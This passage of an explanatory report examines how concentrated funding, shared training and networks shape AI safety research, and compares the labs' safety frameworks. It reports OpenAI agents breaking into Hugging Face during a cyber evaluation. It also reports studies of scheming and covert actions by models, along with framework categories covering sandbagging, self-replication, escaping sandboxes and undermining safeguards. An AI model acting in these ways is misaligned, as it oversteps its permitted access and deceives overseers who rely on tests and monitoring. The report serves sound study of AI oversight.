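The other main philanthropic funders together gave very roughly $150 million in 2025, which would put Coefficient Giving's share at about 70%. Under mid-2026 projections, its share would fall to about 56% in 2026, even though its spending would almost triple. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, could direct about $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation about $250 million. These shares are approximate because some totals are guesses and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

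Several smaller funders belong to the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025. MATS thanks that fund, Coefficient Giving and Longview for the donations that keep it running. The three funders may each have judged the programme good independently, or they may have asked the same people for advice. If they shared advisers, their judgments would be correlated, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence of the programme's quality.

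The history of Timaeus, a research group that studies how models develop during training, shows how closely these roles can overlap. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland had been a MATS fellow. According to Manifund, a platform where selected individuals decide how to give away other people's money, Timaeus got its first $143,000 in August 2023. The four people who approved the funding included Kidd, who ran MATS, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and MATS mentor. Timaeus later merged with Irving's Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. At each step, people who knew the field well backed researchers they could judge. Someone with an equally good idea but no such contacts would have found it harder to get the first $143,000.

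Some AI safety funding comes from outside this circle, but less than one might expect. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Open Philanthropy partnered with the National Science Foundation on a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023 and paid part of the cost. In 2025 the British government launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to AI safety research in 2025. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totalling $450,000, for meetings between scientists from different countries.

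The next large source of funding may be the labs themselves. The OpenAI Foundation owns a substantial stake in OpenAI and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and employees have pledged shares that the company has promised to match. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a surge in donations, though it doesn't know its size or timing. These donors may add less variety than new donors normally would, because many of them will have learned about AI risk while working at a lab, and the value of their gifts will depend on how well that lab does.

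### Early money in the labs

Donors worried about AI also helped the labs get started. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI provided $30 million over three years and came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested in that round. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and, with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. The Center is a Swiss non-profit that now funds AI safety under the name Macroscopic Ventures.

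Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million second funding round in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators later sold its stake in Anthropic to repay creditors.

These investments are strong evidence of common financial backing, especially for Anthropic, but weaker evidence of continuing control. The two rounds together raised about $700 million, while Amazon alone had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. The early backers may have helped decide whether the company would exist and who would run it, but later investors paid for most of its growth.

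### How training and grants could narrow views

Programmes can narrow a field by choosing people who already share its outlook. MATS tells applicants that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risks, and that they should already know the field's models of those risks. It also scores applicants on "ToC alignment", which probably measures how well their theory of change (how they expect their work to reduce risk) fits the programme. MATS recommends keeping the score as an effective screen that takes few resources.

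A charity has good reason to pick people who care about its mission. But a newcomer who thinks the field has misunderstood the danger will probably score badly, and that person may be the one who would notice a threat others have missed.

MATS can't easily tell what it loses this way. It checks its choices against mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The information in the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The mentors belong to the same field that designed the selection, and their ratings measure how well fellows did the work the mentors had in mind. The programme also has no ratings for the people it turned away.

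Mentors also influence which subjects newcomers study. Those at MATS include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as non-profits and the British government. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rate the people who apply to be mentors, and that these ratings largely determine which topics the programme covers. By topic, the cohort at the time of the interview broke down roughly as follows:

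| Subject | Share |
|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 27% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 26% |
| Overseeing and controlling AI systems | 18% |
| How AI agents behave and interact | 12% |
| Governance | 10% |
| Security | 9% |

This is a fairly even spread of methods. Governance gets a small share because the raters have tended to score its researchers low, even though many of the raters work on governance themselves. Kidd's explanations were that governance research is harder to do well, that technical work offers more promising directions, and that other programmes already specialise in governance. He also thought the raters as a whole might be biased, and said MATS picks some mentors for variety. That should help with neglected methods more than with neglected threats, since every project still has to serve the same goal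 of preventing a catastrophe.

Grants can steer research even when a donor gives no instructions, because applicants guess what the donor wants. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Transformer notes that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed that surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. In a 2024 paper, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe drily described the field's pull: students need advisers, funders need people to give money to, and "there is free pizza".

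This kind of influence is hard to trace because public records list the grants a donor made, but not the proposals it refused or the ones nobody bothered to write. Hendrycks's explanation is also hard to separate from a simpler one, that many people find interpretability promising. The fashion for interpretability has also had limits. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, which a lab committed to a shared orthodoxy would have found harder to do.

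Kidd, an insider in the field, partly agrees with the critics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI safety had historically concentrated too heavily on whichever research agenda looked best, and he argued for a broad portfolio instead. But he thought the field's central ideas were still its most promising, and that strong experimenters should not drop them to look for new ones. His position is close to Kitcher's argument for dividing scientific labour even among people who agree.

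Coefficient Giving's recent changes could make its grants more or less varied. To move faster, it now requires only one person besides the investigating grantmaker to actively approve a typical grant. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Quick decisions by individuals can let through an unusual proposal that a committee would have watered down, but they also leave fewer people to notice when a grantmaker is relying on familiar names.

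The donor also wants more staff of frontier AI companies to leave and start their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious safety work. Former staff understand the newest models better than almost anyone outside the companies. But if they found many of the next generation of non-profits, the people checking the labs will largely have learned what to look for while working there.

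### Whom the donors influence most

The labs are funded by investment and sales and don't need donors' money, so donors don't influence them mainly through money. A philanthropist who disliked a lab's safety policy could do little by threatening to withhold a grant. Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving helps fund, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

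Pay gives the labs a further advantage. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab might earn about $350,000 a year, while FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, paid its research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Some non-profits pay far more than that, but none can offer shares in a fast-growing company. A researcher trained with a donor's money can therefore end up at a lab, where the donor no longer has a say in their work.

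Commercial pressure can also narrow research at the labs. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's reviewers searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Grant applicants make similar guesses about what a donor will fund. If safety teams at several labs avoid the same awkward subjects, commercial pressure may explain it as well as their shared training does.

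Donors have far more power over organisations outside the labs. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years. A non-profit can grow quickly with grants of this size, but a group that sees the problem differently and has no comparable donor may never employ more than a few people.

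This affects the labs indirectly, because outsiders are supposed to catch what the labs miss. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the same few donors decide which outside groups can afford such work, those groups may look for the same dangers as the labs even when they don't depend on the labs for money.

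Donors can still influence the labs through the researchers whose training they fund. MATS has sent researchers to the labs, and some bring their mentors' sense of which problems matter. This route may become less important as the labs expand their own fellowships. An Anthropic fellow who works on a project chosen with an Anthropic mentor and then takes a job there does not need a donor. Any narrowing of perspective would then come from a company training new staff in its own priorities, which is common in most industries.

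The donors' defenders can fairly reply that funding was concentrated because hardly anyone else wanted to pay. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". A field with few donors will reflect those donors. This argument explains the past well, but it matters less now that the subject is popular, since a donor that expects to give away more than $1 billion in a year could pay for many approaches that its own advisers doubt.

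The donors also fund critics and unusual research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, although Tallinn, who finances it, was an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer, which published the complaint about the field's insularity, discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Kidd credited Coefficient Giving with recently backing a range of unusual research, including Principles of Intelligence, a programme for long-shot work on interpretability and agency. He had reason to be generous because MATS depends on the same donor, but the grants are real.

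Most of the labs' critics in this list, however, share the donors' belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree with the labs about how fast to go, whom to trust or which safeguards will work. The donors' published grants show that they will fund criticism of the labs' conduct, but give much less reason to think they would fund a critic who believes the labs are preparing for the wrong disasters, which would be a better test of their openness.

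## How far safety researchers and lab leaders agree

People who trained together and took money from the same donors may still disagree about AI. Outside scholars tend to describe the safety community as closed, but interviewers who ask its members what they think find a good deal of disagreement.

### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wrote one of the main outside studies, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and its own methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began by examining grants from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. They then turned to the community's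 forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Forums and career advisers draw people into the field. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the forums, joins a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers on making them safer.

Forecasting turns community members' judgements into dates and probabilities, which people well outside the community also use. Hendrix (2024) recalled in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Senator Chuck Schumer tried to get everyone in the room at a US Senate forum on AI to estimate their "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe.

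Research often appears on the forums without peer review, so members can build on one another's work quickly. Prizes pay people to work on questions the community has chosen. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund invited criticism on a question it had chosen, offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its own estimates of AI risk.

Ahmed told Overthink that people attracted to these ideas came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. This is good evidence that they shared sources, but weaker evidence that they agreed with each other. Some professors took FTX money as they would any other grant. Ahmed also told Hendrix about meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise because they liked the community, though they disagreed with some of the ideas.

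Ahmed and colleagues had no comparison group and chose not to examine rival communities in depth. Most academic fields have standard books, favourite donors and prizes, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or particle physics. They also started from one donor's grants, which led them to the people with the closest ties to that donor.

The critics also have their own circle. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that they had gathered work on power in AI that was hard to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had complained that some of these papers generalised too much about people. The editors saw this as pressure not to criticise the field, but safety researchers could say the same about journals that rejected their work.

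Ahmed also urged policymakers not to give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety. That advice now looks mistaken, given Anthropic's later biology results and the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress, so the group may have been right about the urgency despite being closed.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classed papers that matched only one set of terms as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics, and the other 9.5% as mixed. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking co-authors.

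The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it is the share of links that join two authors of the same kind, which was 83.1%. Random pairing within a pool of two similar-sized groups would give about 50%.

To test whether the 83.1% figure could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the network with null models, which are altered copies that lack the pattern being tested. One kind keeps every link but shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they link to. Based on 1,000 runs of each, a figure that high looked very unlikely to arise by chance.

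The method exaggerates the gap, however. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes their labels more alike. Under the strict definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written together, because their joint paper would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Homophily among pure authors would then be 100% by definition. The calculation must have used looser definitions, but the paper doesn't give them. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because shuffled labels no longer depend on the authors' papers. A fairer test would label the authors in each pair using only papers they didn't write together.

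By the paper's count, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. An author needs only one paper with one term from the other list to count as mixed, so this doesn't prove that half the field works on both subjects. But it suggests that the field isn't split into two completely separate groups.

The other well-known finding is that a few people hold the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors:

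| Authors with the most links | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but these results rank authors. More importantly, the top 5% of authors would account for 86.4% of the chains even if the safety and ethics labels were meaningless. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, and the divide between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points to that share.

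Distances between researchers follow a similar pattern. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But among pairs of ethics researchers, the share is slightly lower still, at 15.0%.

None of this measures the labs separately. The study also excludes preprints (papers released without peer review), which make up much of safety researchers' published work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, partly corrected for this by adding preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They used a language model to rate 3,555 papers on how far each one engaged with the other field and combined both fields' concerns.

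The researchers classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". This label doesn't imply hostility, since a paper on reading a neural network's internal signals would earn it merely by keeping to its subject. Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers rejected the other side outright. The ratings are also somewhat unreliable. When the researchers checked them by hand, their initial agreement was modest, and it became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

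### When researchers expect the same result

A closed community is most harmful when its members also judge one another's evidence. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, raised this worry in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language.

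Those attempts began with exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Some people took this as a new compound word, but Washoe may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later trained another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed Nim was making sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly copying the teachers' recent signs.

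Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in scheming research: it relied too much on striking examples, had too little theory, and used language that credited models with human motives. They also pointed out that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group of researchers, many of whom already expected dangerous AI soon. They considered groupthink a constant danger. They did not rule out scheming, but they wanted better experiments.

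*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* gives some support to the complaint about checking. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share that cite any such check could plausibly be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their own limitations.

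Later work answered part of the criticism. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported how often models took covert actions across a large set of test situations, instead of relying on a few vivid transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. The break-in does not prove that the agents were scheming, but it gave people outside the community a reason to take misbehaving agents seriously. The comparison with ape language is still useful as advice on method. Summerfield and colleagues never quite predicted that scheming would disappear under scrutiny, and such a prediction would look much weaker now.

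### What researchers say when asked

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the non-profit FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Their answers are dated, since they concerned models of GPT-4's generation, but they are a rare record of experts' views in their own words. McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected.

Seven people accepted, to some degree, the classic story in which a capable AI system with the wrong goals seizes power. Two explicitly rejected it, including Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, who said that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. He thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for one.

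Other interviewees worried about different disasters. Nora Belrose put the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5% and of AI takeover at about 1%, and favoured open-source AI as a remedy for the inequality. Daniel Filan imagined machines that run their own economy and confine people to something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, feared that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy trust in banks and courts, much as a rumour starts a bank run. Hers was the least familiar of these scenarios, and she was trained well outside computer science. The theory of viewpoint diversity would predict this, but one case is weak evidence.

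They also disagreed about remedies. Six people were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, but two spoke against it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more work on testing models from the outside, which Cotra thought could get "up to 85% of what we need". Three people opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it.

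Several interviewees made the same criticisms as outside critics. Eight called the field too insular, and nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract arguments such as those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Four said people did not think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad.

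McLean warns against treating these numbers as vote counts, because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean also chose interviewees partly for their range of opinions, which would make the field look more divided than it is. But nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so one of the field's most distinctive positions was missing. Everyone in the sample accepted at least some existential risk from AI.

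A newer survey, Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reached people outside that circle. It found two broad outlooks among 111 AI experts, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts knew the fewest such concepts. Safety researchers can take this as a sign that people worry once they understand the arguments, while critics can reply that people who already worry go on to learn the community's vocabulary, and one survey isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

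Safety researchers also disagree about how many schools of thought they have. One online argument concerned Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the groups around Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley whose circle includes METR and Redwood Research. One participant thought DeepMind's safety staff were at least as close to the Berkeley groups as Anthropic's were. Another saw three separate clusters. A third said DeepMind's team had its own scene, though it was closer to Berkeley's than to any other. Someone also singled out the DeepMind team's work on causality as unusually independent.

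One participant in the same argument believed that Anthropic as a company held very different views from the Berkeley groups and gave little weight to the risk of misaligned AI. If that is right, a lab's safety researchers may have more in common with safety researchers elsewhere than with colleagues at their own lab. How far the labs agree then depends on who makes the decisions inside each one.

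### Lab leaders in public

Lab leaders quarrelled publicly twice in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

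Suleyman rejects Anthropic's policy because of the threat of loss of control, which Anthropic also takes seriously. They disagree sharply about how to guard against it.

The other dispute was about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions over, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

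These statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, because each company gains customers and political allies by looking more responsible than its rivals. Some people in the industry hold views that no chief executive would defend in public. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun on a man who worried less about humans losing out to AI than about "the monkeys" (humans) still running things. Sun did not think this view was common in the labs.

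### The charge of a common ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer the broadest explanation for what the labs have in common. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety during that time, now criticises them.

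Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in the labs but not why anyone founded them. In Torres's account, the founders took from the movements a belief that machine superintelligence would be the most important event in history. The superintelligence would bring a utopia if its values were right and destroy humanity by default if they were wrong. That belief gives people a reason both to fear the technology and to build it first.

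Gebru and Torres also object to how the movements define their terms. Toby Ord, a philosopher and effective altruist, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Torres argues that for many believers this potential lies in replacing our species with "posthuman" descendants, so a future in which ordinary people carried on might count as a catastrophe. Torres finds almost nothing in this literature about what the future should look like from indigenous, Islamic, feminist or disabled people's perspectives.

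McLean's interviews give some support to the narrower point about definitions. Most interviewees understood "existential catastrophe" in Ord's sense without prompting, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. A shared definition can determine which harms seem worth discussing before any argument starts.

The larger claim has two problems. First, as Bristow and colleagues record, safety researchers reply that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Second, Torres concedes that many lab employees reject these visions or are unaware of them, and has contacts at DeepMind who work on specific problems and dislike the ideology. A belief that many employees don't hold can help explain why a company exists, but it is a poor explanation of what those employees choose to test for.

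Carla Zoe Cremer made a more modest criticism from within effective altruism in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020). The movement admits that it doesn't know how to do the most good, so it depends on noticing its mistakes. Yet its organisations looked for "value-aligned" people, which in practice meant people who agreed with its methods and priorities as well as its basic aim. Cremer argued that such people defer to the same few leaders and are less likely to tell them they are wrong.

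Defenders can answer that trust saves a small organisation a great deal of supervision. This is a good reason to insist on shared aims, but much less so on shared methods, because someone who wants to prevent the same disasters by other means does not threaten the mission.

The collapse of FTX is weaker evidence for Cremer's view than it first seemed. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund, whose staff worried about the survival of humanity, had foreseen the danger to the fund itself. But professional investors with no ties to effective altruism had also put large sums into FTX, and variety alone did not protect them. A more varied movement might still have asked harder questions.

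### Different odds, the same list

Disagreement about the probability of a threat reveals little about blind spots, because everyone who gives an estimate has already thought of the threat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussion of AI, worried experts and sceptics ended more than a hundredfold apart on the chance of catastrophe, but they were still rating the same event. Surveys usually have the same weakness, since respondents rate only the threats on the questionnaire and any threat its designers overlooked cannot appear in the results.

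Open interviews are better than fixed-choice questions at showing which risks experts worry about. The experts McLean interviewed raised inequality, lost trust and gradual disempowerment without choosing from a list, which suggests that the community worries about more risks than its critics think. But McLean asked about *existential* catastrophe, so smaller harms were unlikely to come up.

People can also agree on remedies while disagreeing about the risks. *AI Discourse Analyzed* describes an exercise in which AI extracted the main themes from hand-picked essays about where AI is heading. The essays disagreed about how fast AI would progress, how hard alignment would be and which existential risk mattered most, but their shared recommendations included technical safety research, protection against misuse, and national and international governance. Because the essays were hand-picked, they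 can't represent the whole field.

Comparing the subjects one research community studies with another's can help show what it leaves out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that lack of recourse against automated decisions, unequal environmental harm and algorithmic management of workers appeared almost entirely in ethics papers. Collusion between AI agents, self-improving systems and misleading chains of reasoning appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use.

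*Whose Safety?* found an even starker contrast, with only 11% of safety papers mentioning harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This is partly because the method gave each paper a single main subject and defined research on discrimination as ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have been counted as ethics, even if a safety researcher wrote it.

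Most of these omissions are not blind spots in the strict sense. About 40% of the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined mention AI ethics at least in passing, so their writers know about the subject and have left it to others, which may be a reasonable division of labour or a bad set of priorities.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of the fish in a second catch are marked. The same method can estimate the total number of threats, including those nobody has listed. If one team lists *a* threats, another lists *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. If each team lists 10 and they share 5, the estimate is 20. The teams have named 15 between them, so about 5 are still missing. If they share 9, the estimate is about 11, and they seem to have found everything.

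The formula assumes that the teams worked independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. Teams that learned from the same books will share more items, and so will any two teams if some threats are obvious. Both effects inflate m, so the formula underestimates how many threats are missing. Greater overlap between two related labs' lists will therefore make the lists look more complete, even if they aren't.

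## Which threats the labs' safety frameworks cover and omit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. They differ in how they treat most other threats.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at least a year older. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI was still using version 2 on 1 September 2026, when it gave its Astra model the highest rating for cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

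| Threat | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Tracked | Critical and lower thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research | Same thresholds as biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked | Critical threshold |
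| AI that automates AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Two critical thresholds |
| AI that acts against its operators | Threshold | Research | Lower threshold |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Left to other policies | Critical threshold, still exploratory |

OpenAI tests for its tracked threats before each major release and prepares safeguards against them. Its research categories are mostly threats for which it still lacks a mature threat model or a good test. Google DeepMind's critical thresholds concern severe harm, and version 3.1 of its framework added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe.

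### Where the lists differ

On biological weapons, all three labs worry about people who lack the skills or resources to make a weapon without help. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI describes a "novice" with basic relevant training, and Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second threshold for models that could help experts create new weapons. Google DeepMind has no such threshold, and it recommends only moderately strong protection for the weights of a model that reaches its critical threshold, because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic's second threshold covers a weapons programme with millions of dollars, and at that level Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights against much stronger attackers. Google DeepMind's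 main scenario therefore omits a threat central to Anthropic's second one, a well-funded group that steals a model.

The labs also measure the automation of AI research differently. Anthropic's threshold applies when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's highest threshold applies when a model is a better research scientist than any human, or when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold speed-up could meet Anthropic's test for pace without meeting OpenAI's. Google DeepMind looks for a substantial acceleration from historical rates or for the full automation of any Google team working to improve AI.

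Anthropic's threshold also covers other fields where rapid research could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests only for AI research, partly because it finds that easier to assess.

The most surprising gap in Anthropic's list is cyberattack. METR counted cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2 of the policy, but version 3.4 has no threshold for them. Anthropic has plainly considered the threat, so the omission is not a blind spot. Under the policy, the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months must cover the listed threats "at a minimum", so the company can add others. But without a threshold, the policy doesn't specify in advance how capable a model must be at hacking before Anthropic strengthens its safeguards.

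OpenAI's framework requires more for AI that acts against its operators than the "research" label suggests. It divides the threat into four categories: acting for long periods without direction, underperforming on purpose in tests, self-replication, and undermining safeguards. If a model can act alone for long periods and also reaches a high level on any tracked threat, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI also warned in the framework, 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, that such a model might get past sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test models, if it was good at hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

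OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, fills some of the gaps in the company's list, though unevenly. It sets three capability levels for loss of control. At the highest, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control. These levels are exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. The document also includes manipulation, but OpenAI sets no levels for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A lab can therefore list a threat without having any test for it that could stop a release. OpenAI says the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

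### How the labs justify their lists

OpenAI gives the most explicit reasons for its choices, in the five criteria that a tracked threat must meet. One criterion is that the harm be "severe", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would meet the lower bar but would not count as "severe" under the five criteria unless it also caused grave injury to thousands or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

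Anthropic describes its scope as the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most", such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It deliberately sets no numerical threshold for harm. Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need. It says it chose its risk domains because early research suggested that serious harm was most likely to arise there.

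These methods all favour harms that can be traced to what a single model can do. OpenAI tracks a threat only if it can be measured, and Anthropic currently tests the kind of automated research that is easiest to assess. This is sensible for a policy that staff must use to decide when to stop a release. But the labs will then tend to leave out the same harms, such as those that build up slowly, come from many AI systems together, or depend on how institutions respond. A company with entirely different intellectual origins would probably leave them out too if it built its policy around tests of individual models.

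Mowshowitz, writing about persuasion, objected that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI's research categories partly answer this objection because they let the company work on a threat before there is a good test for it, but they don't include persuasion.

Including a threat in a framework doesn't guarantee that safeguards will be ready in time. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the safeguards for the "Critical" level of cyber capability unspecified and required the company to halt further development of any model at that level until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the revision. As a precaution, OpenAI had paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Whether that satisfied the framework depends on whether those controls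 count as the missing safeguards. The problem was a lack of preparation for a threat OpenAI had listed since 2023.

### Standards that depend on rivals

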